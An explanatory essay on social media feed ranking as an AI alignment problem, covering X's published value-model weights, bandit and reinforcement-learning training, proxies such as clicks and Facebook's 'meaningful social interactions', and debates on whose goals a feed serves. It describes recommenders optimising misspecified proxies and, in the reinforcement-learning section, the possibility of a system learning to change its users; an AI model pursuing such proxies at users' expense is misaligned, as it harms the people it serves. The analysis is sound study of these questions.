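# Social media recommender systems as an alignment problem of their own

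## How a feed is ranked, and what alignment means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. Shops use recommender systems to suggest products, and streaming services use them to suggest films and songs. On social media the items are posts, and the recommender system fills the feed, the scrolling list people see when they open the app. The system has to leave out nearly all posts. In 2023 Twitter (now X) had roughly 500 million new posts a day, of which any one person would see a handful.

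The system's operator, the company that builds and runs it, cannot ask each person after each post whether it was worth their time. But it can record what people click, like, reply to and share, and how long they watch. These recorded reactions are usually called engagement. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes Facebook's ranking as software that infers a person's interests from the posts they like and comment on, what they watch, and thousands of other signals.

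Critics blame this way of ranking for compulsive use, political hostility and damage to mental health. Some researchers frame the complaint as a problem of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They see the feed as an early and very widely used example of software that is much better at raising a number than at serving its users. How far this view holds depends on what the software computes, who chooses those quantities, and whose interests it should serve.

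### From candidate posts to a finished feed

Each time someone opens the app, the operator's software builds a feed in a second or two. Twitter's software did this about 5 billion times a day in 2023.

The system starts by gathering candidates. No model could closely examine hundreds of millions of posts in the time available, so faster methods cut the pool to about 1,500. On average, half of Twitter's candidates came from accounts the user followed. A model estimated how likely the user was to interact with each of these accounts, and those with higher estimates contributed more posts. The other half came from accounts the user didn't follow. To find these posts, Twitter looked at what people the user followed, or people with similar tastes, had reacted to. It also used embeddings, which represent users and posts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar users and posts. A post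 whose numbers were close to the user's became a candidate even if nobody the user followed had interacted with it.

Next, a neural network estimates, for every candidate, the probability that the user will react in each of several ways. Twitter's 2023 network had about 48 million parameters and used thousands of features to produce ten probabilities. The code X published in January 2026 lists fifteen predicted actions. Eleven are reactions an operator would ordinarily welcome, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click or a pause over the post. The other four are a tap on "not interested", a mute, a block and a report.

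Fifteen numbers per post do not put posts in order, so the software reduces them to one. The formula that does this is the value model. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Welcome reactions carry positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

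Before scoring posts, X filters out duplicates, posts containing muted words and posts the user has already seen. After scoring, it lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one near the top, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and removes spam and violent material. It then mixes in advertisements.

### What the weights do

A user might have a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 6% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, so A ranks first. If a like instead has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 13.5, A scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and B scores 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83, so B ranks first.

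The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. The order reverses once a reply weighs more than 1.2 times as much as a like, and the operator sets those weights. If posts that draw replies tend to be ones people want to argue with, giving replies more weight moves those posts up the feed.

The weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply are Twitter's own, published alongside its code in 2023. Two secondary accounts agree on them. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the list by parameter name, including 1.0 for a retweet and 12.0 for a click through to a profile. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web explainer, gives the same values for likes and replies. These figures come from a revised version of the list. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight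 First Amendment Institute, noticed that Twitter had changed the file once soon after publishing it. That probably explains why other accounts give a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, not 13.5 times.

Narayanan considered the formula the most important thing Twitter had revealed, and he pointed out that it was not in the code. Operators store the weights separately because they adjust them often. The rest, in his view, was the kind of engagement predictor most major platforms use.

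The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a given viewer will like or reply to a post, not the number of likes and replies it has already received, so it is wrong to say that one reply "is worth" 27 likes. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) made this mistake by describing the 2023 ranker as a tally of actual likes and shares, which Twitter's own description contradicts. A higher score also does not increase a post's audience proportionally. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that their reach could grow less than twofold or more than fourfold, because each showing produces new reactions, which change later predictions.

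### Three ways to train, and a loop around them

Most of the work in such a system goes into predicting how users will react to posts, and the simplest way to do this is to train a model on the next reaction. The operator logs what a user does each time they see a post, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities match the log as closely as possible. Training rewards the model for accurate predictions, including a correct prediction that nobody will like a post, rather than for getting likes. The pressure towards engagement comes in the next step, when the software sorts posts by a weighted sum of the predictions.

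A model trained this way learns only about posts that the system has chosen to show. A new post by an unknown author has no record, so it scores poorly, isn't shown, and never acquires a record. Bandit methods address this by using some showings to learn about posts with little or no record. They are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing several machines must divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. One common version randomly draws a plausible like rate for each post from the range that the evidence allows, then shows the post with the highest draw. Suppose one post has 1 like from 10 showings and another has 100 from 1,000. Both have a rate of 10%, but the range for the first post is far wider, so it will sometimes draw a very high rate and be shown.

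Standard bandits still count only the immediate reaction. Reinforcement learning over many steps counts what comes after as well. The system receives a reward at each step, and training raises the expected total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present recommendation, r₂ the reward for the following one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Imagine a post that earns a reward of 1 and after which the user closes the app, and another that earns 0.6 and leads to two more rewards of 0.6. With γ at 0.9 the total for the second post is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63. A myopic system, meaning one trained only on the immediate response to each recommendation, would show the post that earns 1. A system trained over many steps would show the other. Since later rewards depend on what the user is like by then, training of this kind could in principle favour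 recommendations that change the user, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued.

All three sit inside a slower process that involves people. Engineers propose a change, such as a new weight, a new input or a bigger model. They then run an A/B test, giving the changed version to a random group of users and comparing the results with those of a group that keeps the old one. If the headline numbers improve, the change stays. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the standard ways of steering a recommender, in which staff track a quantity as a top-line metric and prefer to launch changes that improve it.

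This outer loop is also an optimiser, though a coarse one. It matters for alignment because it can select for effects that the model's own training leaves out. Suppose a heavier weight on replies makes people come back more often over the following month. A myopic model isn't trained to account for that, but if staff judge tests by monthly visits, they will keep the heavier weight. The platform will then have moved towards whatever brings people back, though no person or model planned it. However, a two-week test will miss a harm that takes a year to appear.

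### What X has published

The January 2026 release is useful because it describes a recent system at one of the large platforms. The ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, an open language model by xAI. It takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares together with a candidate post, and outputs the fifteen probabilities rather than text. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so that no engineer tells the model which properties of a post to consider. Phoenix scores each candidate separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch.

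X has completely replaced its model since 2023 but kept the basic design. It still predicts reactions to a post, weights them and adds them up, and the sum includes only reactions to that post.

X left the weights, which settle the order of posts, out of the January code, citing security. Engadget reported that X also held back the trained model and any information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release a "redacted" version and said that no one could use it for an audit. The worked example supports his point, since an outsider who has the formula and the predictions but not the weights still cannot tell whether A or B comes first.

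X has since filled some of the gaps. In May 2026, it added a small pre-trained version of Phoenix and a script that runs the candidate search and ranking end to end (X, 2026). On 13 August, it added a configuration with working weights, according to Antipov's (2026) article in the Russian trade press, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X still keeps private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them (Business Standard, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

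JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts a like at 0.5, a reply at 5 and a report at −234. It is a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, not a statement by X. With those weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.32, so B still ranks higher, but by less than before. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the ranking. If B also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reported by this user, it would lose 0.234 and drop below A.

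The adjustments after the sum can also reverse the order of two posts. According to JOPR, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, the fourth about 34%, and none falls below 25%. If B came from an account the user does not follow and were that author's fourth post in the pool, its score would fall from 0.32 to about 0.08, again below A. The code also lifts one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, as a trial. It includes a bandit algorithm for choosing that post, but the algorithm is off by default.

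Since 2023, X has added dwelling, the time a person pauses over a post, to the predictions it uses to rank the feed. Narayanan had welcomed its apparent absence because people pause over trash that they would never share. In JOPR's reading, each predicted second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds would add as much as a like predicted with certainty. These values are all likely to change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user, Mick, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 by late September.

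### Alignment, principals and proxies

Stray and colleagues define the value alignment problem as that of making an AI system act in line with the values of its principal, the person or group whose goals it should serve. The term "principal" comes from the theory of delegation, in which a principal (such as a client) relies on an agent (such as a lawyer) who may have other interests or may misunderstand the instructions.

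A feed has no obvious principal. The 2021 paper names users, system designers, and society as a whole. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes alignment more narrowly, as getting AI systems to enact the intentions of their designers and users even though nobody can specify the correct action for every case. It adds that those affected include people who make the posts and people who never use the platform. A feed that serves one of these groups perfectly may fail another, and the definition alone does not determine which failure counts as misalignment.

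Whoever the principal is, the system cannot directly optimise for "posts worth this person's time", because no log contains that quantity. It instead optimises a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal. Clicks, an early proxy, rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content behind them. This led to clickbait, which the 2021 paper counts among the earliest recognised cases of recommender misalignment. Yahoo and Facebook responded by adding a measure of how long people spent on a page before coming back, and Facebook also used the ratio of clicks to shares. Later, most large platforms trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, and these worked better than the hand-made measures. But a new proxy has its own gaps. Moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction, according to the paper.

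In the clickbait case, the software met its objective by finding posts that people would click. The fault lay in choosing clicks as the objective. Alignment researchers call this a misspecified objective, or a failure of outer alignment. A system can also go wrong when the objective is sound, if training produces a model that follows a different rule which matches the objective only on the training data. This is a failure of inner alignment. Suppose an operator trains a model to find posts that people will say, a month later, they were glad to have read. If most of those posts in the training data were long, the model may learn to favour length. It will then do well in tests that resemble the training data and badly among users whose best posts are short.

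Checking a system against its own stated objective helps show whether the objective or the training is at fault. If the system scores well and people are still worse off, somebody chose the wrong objective. If it scores badly as soon as conditions change, the objective may be fine and the training has failed. Some problems with feeds are close to the second kind. For example, platforms have tried classifiers that detect "toxic" comments, and these can misread what people say in ways biased by race and gender, which is not part of the aim (though the human labels may also be at fault). Most complaints about feeds, however, concern the objective. With X's model, for example, people worry about the effects of predicting accurately who will reply.

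### Where "recommender alignment" came from

The machine learning researchers Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon did much to bring the phrase into use. They wrote *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and labour do the most good. They used "alignment" to mean that a recommender should optimise more for what users would want with more information and time to deliberate, and less for what they want in the moment. It should also take less effort for users to supervise and carry less risk of severe unwanted effects such as manipulation.

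They argued mainly that work on recommenders would help with the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. The two problems share technical parts, such as learning values from human feedback and withstanding adversaries, and recommenders already had billions of users on whom ideas could be tested quickly. They guessed that aligning recommenders might solve 1 to 10% of the AGI alignment problem. They also warned that success with feeds might give people false confidence in techniques that stop working on more capable systems.

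They also roughly estimated the direct harm. People spent some 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better alignment improved that time by 1%, the gain would be a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was an assumption, and Vendrov wrote that he had very little confidence in such figures. In October 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly due to recommender systems was weak and speculative. They said their main argument did not strongly depend on that evidence, which is true of the argument about AGI but not of the million-year estimate.

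Both men were among the five people who wrote the 2021 paper that defined the "recommender alignment problem" and turned the idea into a research programme. Stray and colleagues found a three-stage pattern in case studies from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and elsewhere. Staff notice and name an unwanted outcome, build a measure of it, usually a classifier trained on labelled examples, and adjust the ranking until the measure improves. This had worked for many problems, but they objected that it deals with one problem at a time, often after the damage has spread, and that the problems noticed are those visible to the designers and their friends. They wanted methods that learn values from the people affected, and they argued that people's considered, retrospective judgements are better evidence of those values than their immediate reactions.

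## When a harmful feed counts as an alignment failure

People who call recommenders misaligned often make several claims at once. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, writes that most recommenders optimise metrics that are easy to measure but fit users' best interests imperfectly, and that political polarisation, addiction and fake news have resulted. One reader might agree that the metrics are poor and doubt that they cause polarisation. Another might accept both points but blame companies that chase advertising money, in which case the word "alignment" adds little. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

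1. A process that optimises a specified measure chooses the feed.
2. There is an identifiable principal whose goals the feed should serve.
3. The measure departs from those goals.
4. Optimising the measure causes harm that another ranking would avoid.
5. The failure amounts to more than an operator getting what it wants.

If any of these is false, the harm may still be real and somebody may still be to blame for it, but there is no good case for calling it an alignment failure or treating it as one. An alignment failure needs a better objective, or a better way of training a system towards it, whereas other harms need police, moderators, regulators or new management.

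### Harms that have other causes

The premise that an optimising process chooses the feed excludes harm that does not pass through the ranking, such as bullying by private message. In their post, Vendrov and Nixon blamed recommenders for harms including reduced cognitive capacity, but the paper they linked to was about phones. The reader whose criticism led them to add their cautionary note asked why recommenders should be blamed for that when email could just as easily be the cause.

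Moderation errors aren't alignment failures either. A moderator decides whether a post breaks a rule, and errs by leaving up a threat or taking down a joke. The ranking software then orders whatever remains. *@elonmusk and @twitter*, a 2022 Brookings policy brief, makes this distinction. Removing posts that break the rules still lets the recommender spread posts that nearly break them, and the brief asserts, without giving figures, that such posts often draw the most engagement. A platform could therefore make no moderation errors and still rank posts by a badly chosen objective.

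Misuse is different again, because the person doing the harm has aims of their own. Drug cartels and human traffickers did business on Facebook, according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. They would want to use the platform however it ranked posts, so their activity is evidence of an alignment failure only to the extent that the ranking helped them reach an audience. Misuse is harder to separate from alignment failure when the ranking itself rewards bad behaviour. If a publisher writes lurid headlines because they rank well, changing the formula removes the reason for writing them, but it would not give a trafficker a reason to stop.

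Bad news upsets people in any order, and people who quarrel online may also quarrel offline. So to say that a ranking caused harm, a critic has to name another ranking that would have led to less harm, and showing that usually takes an experiment.

Market failure is harder to separate from misalignment. Economists use the term when buyers and sellers each act sensibly but still leave people worse off than they could be, often because part of the harm falls on somebody outside the deal. Vendrov and Nixon asked why recommenders weren't already aligned, given that firms rarely pass up profit. They considered that aligned recommenders might not be worth much, or might be extremely difficult and expensive to build. The solution might also be a public good, in which each firm underinvests because the others would share the benefit. They guessed that the cause was a mixture of difficulty and underinvestment.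 The difficulty is an alignment problem, but the underinvestment is a market failure, which a research funder could correct without changing any feed. One platform can easily have both problems, since a market failure may explain why its operator never looked for a better objective.

The remaining case is conflict of interest, where an operator knows its ranking harms people but continues because it profits. Similarly, a financial adviser who recommends a fund because it pays the highest commission understands what the client wants but puts their own income first. The last premise separates such cases from alignment failures, but applying it requires first deciding whose goals count.

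### Whose goals the feed should serve

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, argue that writers on AI alignment have not paid enough attention to whom a system should be aligned with. Many define alignment as agreement with "our" values or with what "we" want, without saying whether "we" are the people running the system or all of humanity. In the paper's terms, a system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to anyone else, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

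Economists who study delegation assume that the principal and the agent start with different goals, and that the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The principal therefore designs incentives, such as a bonus for sales. With an AI system, the principal supplies the goals. Korinek and Balwit divide this task into working out what one wants, conveying it to the system and getting the system to act on it. On a social media platform, executives might misjudge what they want from the feed. They might know what they want but convey it badly, for example by using the number of comments to measure good conversation. Or they might choose a sound measure that the model predicts poorly.

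The operator is the easiest principal to identify because it writes the value model, reads the test results and can change the model. People within a company disagree, though, so "what the operator wants" usually means what the most senior of them decide. Owners ultimately want a business that is profitable over many years, and they use this month's engagement as a proxy for that. One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post argued that staff who maximise daily users and time on the platform may damage the brand, invite regulation and eventually drive people away. If so, the feed is misaligned even with its owner. How often that happens depends on whether better ranking costs operators money.

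Vendrov and Nixon took the users as principal, which suits a product offered as a service to them. But a user may react to one thing and, on reflection, endorse another, so somebody has to decide which is the goal. Users also care about what appears in one another's feeds. As Stray and colleagues point out, a person who flags a post as misinformation is trying to affect what other people see. A system can also serve each user well while harming people who never use it. The same paper mentions navigation apps that save drivers time by sending them through quiet neighbourhoods, which adds traffic for the residents.

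If society is the principal, the residents' interests count too. Korinek and Balwit include them through externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. One of their examples is a system that promises its users social engagement while creating echo chambers and weakening democratic processes. They do not require externalities to be zero, since a system that does some harm may still be worth having if society would choose that balance of benefit and harm.

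Suppose a feed makes its users angrier about politics, the users are glad of this on reflection, and the company makes money. The feed serves both the company and its users, but it may still fail society if that anger leads users to harass people who have no account.

### Is a profitable feed aligned with its owner?

Another commenter on the same post argued that recommenders were a political or coordination problem, not a research problem, because "the algorithms are already doing what the creators intended", namely maximising engagement. Some well-known definitions of alignment support this view. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By that definition, a feed counts as aligned when it keeps people scrolling for a company that sells their attention. The Brookings brief on Twitter likewise finds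 that the platform's recommender "seems to be in direct alignment", since it is very good at keeping users engaged.

A feed can be in direct alignment, doing what its operator wants, and still impose costs on the public. Korinek and Balwit would call that a failure of social alignment. Korinek had already applied this distinction to Facebook in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, published in December 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines in March 2021, but Facebook became a source of rampant misinformation about them. Korinek counted this as a loss of direct control. He classed most of the other problems in Haugen's documents as social, because Zuckerberg seemed to have put engagement ahead of the common good. He called the direct problem technical and the social one a matter of governance.

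This reply concedes a good deal to the commenter, who said the problem was political, because Korinek calls it an alignment problem but prescribes a regulator. The disagreement is still partly one of substance. Korinek and Balwit note that conveying a goal and implementing it remain difficult when the goal comes from society. If a parliament ordered a platform to reduce polarisation, the platform's engineers would still have to choose something to measure, and that measure could go wrong in the ways that clicks did.

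The more serious problem is that someone has to say what society's goals are. Economists sometimes write them down as a social welfare function, which gives every outcome a score. Suppose ranking A would give three people well-being of 9, 9 and 2, and ranking B would give each of them 6. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being, so A scores higher, by 20 to 18. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the well-being of the worst-off person, so B scores higher, by 6 to 2. Choosing between these functions is a moral decision that no amount of data about the three people can settle.

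Majority voting can fail to settle which feed users should get. For example, three equal groups of users might rank feeds that favour friends, news or entertainment. The first group ranks them in that order. The second puts news first, then entertainment, then friends. The third puts entertainment first, then friends, then news. Friends beat news, news beats entertainment, and entertainment beats friends, each by two groups to one, so every feed loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings that meets a few modest conditions and always avoids such cycles must let one person decide.

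Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard. All three groups would presumably prefer any of these feeds to one full of scams, so society has a partial ordering even though it lacks a complete one. In their formal definition, a system violates social alignment when its choices contradict something on which society generally agrees. The standard doesn't settle questions on which society is divided. Korinek and Balwit add that people tend to agree on less as the group grows, so a city may agree on more than a country does, and a country on more than humanity does.

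Under this definition, social alignment gives much weaker grounds for criticising feeds than it first appears to. Korinek and Balwit use a polarising feed as their example of social misalignment. Most people would probably say they dislike polarisation, but it is far less clear that they agree on how much political argument, or which arguments, they would give up to reduce it. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues more broadly that if people are not aligned with each other, an AI system will struggle to be aligned with humans in general. In *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, the journalist Warzel reports a similar remark by Samidh Chakrabarti, who once led Facebook's civic engagement team. Chakrabarti said that work of this kind essentially requires philosophical and ethical values about what good and bad content is, and about what the network should do to promote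 the good.

A critic who appeals to the wider standard has to defend it and explain who gets to apply it. Korinek and Balwit warn that an operator who sincerely tries to act for society, but is wrong about what society prefers, becomes a dictator unless some democratic process can correct the mistake. A less demanding approach is to rely on rights, which protect a few interests firmly and leave the rest open, or to hold an operator to its own public promises. If a company says that its feed exists to improve users' well-being, a critic doesn't have to settle what society wants before asking whether the feed does that.

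### Whether anyone can measure it

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a more practical objection in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post. The engineer did not know what it meant to ask why recommenders weren't aligned, or how anyone would measure their alignment with users' interests. Without a measurement, the engineer could not tell whether things were improving. The engineer thought Netflix's system was already aligned in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer its recommendations to titles drawn at random.

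Asking users what they wanted did not settle the matter at Netflix. Few users rated anything, and controls for customising recommendations often failed because nobody used them. People said they preferred uplifting documentaries but watched reality crime shows. The engineer asked how anyone should interpret the result if Netflix ranked by what people said they wanted and more of them then cancelled. Netflix also earns its money from subscriptions, not from viewing, so its interests should match its users' as long as people spend their money on what they want.

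The argument from spending works better for Netflix than for a social media feed like Facebook's, which users pay nothing to read. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. An advertiser's payment shows that somebody looked, which is weak evidence that the person was glad to. Doing better than a random selection is also a very low standard. One commenter replied that a recommender should at least leave people better off than if it didn't exist, and doubted that every system does. That commenter had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on YouTube than the commenter wanted.

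Vendrov and Nixon gave a fuller answer in the 2021 paper they wrote with Stray and colleagues. The group agrees that no single definition of value fits every recommender, partly for philosophical reasons and partly because people disagree politically and value depends so much on context. But they argue that many values are widely shared and that researchers have instruments for measuring them. Governments use sets of well-being measures in public policy, an engineering standards body has collected those most relevant to AI, and development economists have ways of measuring agency, roughly a person's control over their own life. Such assessments combine people's reports of how they feel and what they did with ordinary statistics. The group also suggests showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and use, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matched their goals.

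This shows that measurement is possible, but not that anyone had done it well. The paper leaves open which measures work best in each domain and calls for standard tests. A critic commenting on the original post had further doubts about relying on considered judgements. An operator could afford to collect only some thousands of them and would have to predict the rest, so the model might give high scores to terrible posts unlike any in its training data. The people who answered the survey might differ from those who didn't. People might also say in the survey that they wanted none of their "unvirtuous fun", then stop using a feed that left it out.

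The objection is stronger against some claims than others. Claiming that a feed is 80% aligned, or that alignment improved last year, requires the measure that the engineer asked for. The five premises require only evidence that a particular measure departs from a particular goal and that some other ranking would serve that goal better. People can often see that one ranking is worse than another without a scale for scoring both.

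### Clickbait

Early recommenders that ranked by clicks are a clear case of alignment failure, and it takes little measurement to show this. Suppose 100 people see post A, 20 click on it, and 2 of those are glad they did. Another 100 people see post B, 8 click on it, and 6 of those are glad they did. Ranking by clicks puts A first, although B satisfied three times as many people.

Clickbait meets all five premises whether the principal is the user or the operator. It wastes users' time, and although the operator gets clicks, it risks losing visits from people who have learned to expect disappointment. A Facebook employee described this kind of risk in an internal training video about a later problem, too much passive video, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. Publishers who wrote the headlines did gain, and an operator paid by the page view may also gain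 for a while, so the claim that everybody loses holds only over a long enough period.

Perfect control over the software would have solved the problem, because operators who could convey exactly what they wanted would not have asked for A. Clickbait is therefore a failure of direct alignment, and the objection that the system is "aligned with its owner" does not apply.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

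Facebook's 2018 change to News Feed ranking is harder to classify. That January, Zuckerberg changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed at the time, described the purpose in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* as more connecting with people and less consuming media in isolation. In his January announcement, he explained that ranking already used signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. Facebook would now also predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends, and show those higher.

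Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and posts about people's own lives had been declining for years. Staff feared users might eventually stop coming, and the change was meant to reverse the decline.

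Facebook judged its success with a points system. A like earned 1 point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. These points counted interactions that had taken place, unlike the weights in X's value model. Facebook valued emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as much as a like because it took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

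Without the multipliers, a holiday photograph with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would earn 160 points, while a post with 10 likes and 20 significant comments from people arguing would earn 610. Nothing in the scheme, as Hagey and Horwitz describe it, would distinguish a consoling comment from an insulting one.

The change worked by some measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. According to one memo, users got more meaning from what close connections shared than from distant acquaintances' posts, and this material was more trustworthy. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and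 violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new ranking weighted heavily.

People who posted for a living also noticed. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these attacks got the most engagement and "you use what works".

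These reports deserve some caution. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had an interest in blaming the ranking, and a political party that has become more hostile might also want to blame it. The newspaper also cites a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but much of the rise could be due to the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which came at the start of that period and before the ranking changed. The best evidence that another ranking would have avoided some harm comes from Facebook's own tests. Part of the new formula ranked posts higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on them. Early tests showed that reducing this part for civic and health information helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Because the tests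 concerned false content, they do not establish that the formula made political life angrier.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the fix. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad", and would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

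Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways, and that the company had a team to find such exploits and limit the damage. He added that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the company had come to feel that the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Fox Business' *Facebook knows it encourages division, top executives nixed solutions* reports that Zuckerberg similarly argued in private that social media bore little responsibility for polarisation, according to people who had heard him.

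Stone answers the claim that the ranking caused the division, but the argument requires only that the ranking made it worse. His answer does bear on how much of the hostility a different ranking would have prevented. The case looks more like a fault in the measure than the exploitation Backstrom describes, which would be closer to misuse. The Polish and Spanish parties hacked nothing and, by their own account, broke no rule. They published posts, people commented, and the formula rewarded the comments as its designers had intended.

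This was a failure of direct alignment with the goal Zuckerberg announced, at least at first. He wanted people to have better interactions, but his staff counted interactions, which rewarded bad ones along with good ones. The measure did fairly well from the start at the less public goal of keeping people active. Stray and colleagues had listed the change among attempts to promote well-being and noted that Facebook had published nothing about its outcome. The documents suggest that many users found the outcome disappointing.

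By 2020, however, Zuckerberg had been told what the formula was doing and had been offered a partial remedy, and he made its launch depend on its effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI). Any harm after that point that the broader fix would have prevented seems to be more the result of a conflict of interest than of an alignment failure. He may also have believed that the benefits of interaction justified the harm, which is a disagreement about values rather than a fault in the software.

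Anyone who instead judges the change by society's goals has to decide which losses count. Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. By Korinek and Balwit's standard, that loss alone would not be misalignment, because society allows lawful competition even when it badly hurts the losers. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, also disputed the goal, saying that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos.

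### A contented owner and a tabloid editor

Korinek and Balwit give two examples in which the software and the resulting polarisation could be identical, but the operator's attitude differs. In both, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first, he is dismayed, and they class the case as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the second, he finds out and does not change course, and they class it as a failure of social alignment.

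The distinction is useful because the two Marks need different things, though it may seem odd that a system can change category depending on whether its owner minds the harm. The dismayed Mark would use a better objective if somebody gave him one, while the contented Mark would also need a reason to use it, such as a law or pressure from his customers or staff. Many real operators probably resemble a third Mark, who never measures polarisation. He can't claim that the system went against his wishes, because he deliberately avoided forming any. Korinek and Balwit observe that an operator may be unaware of a harm and have too little incentive to find out about it.

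The contented Mark's feed works exactly as he wishes, so if the operator is the principal, the example fails the third premise as well as the fifth, because the measure does not depart from his goals. A critic can revive the argument by naming the users or society as principal, but must then defend that standard and provide evidence that the feed increased polarisation, which the example stipulates. Without that defence, "misaligned" means only that Mark is behaving badly.

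A tabloid editor who chooses each front page by what sold last week raises the same problem without any AI. The editor optimises sales, a measure that departs from what readers would want on reflection, or from what a democracy needs its citizens to know. Another choice of stories would plausibly do less harm. Korinek and Balwit's account of goals and agents is broad enough to cover companies and universities, so it doesn't exclude newspapers. Either tabloids have had an alignment problem for more than a century, or the feed differs from them in some way that matters.

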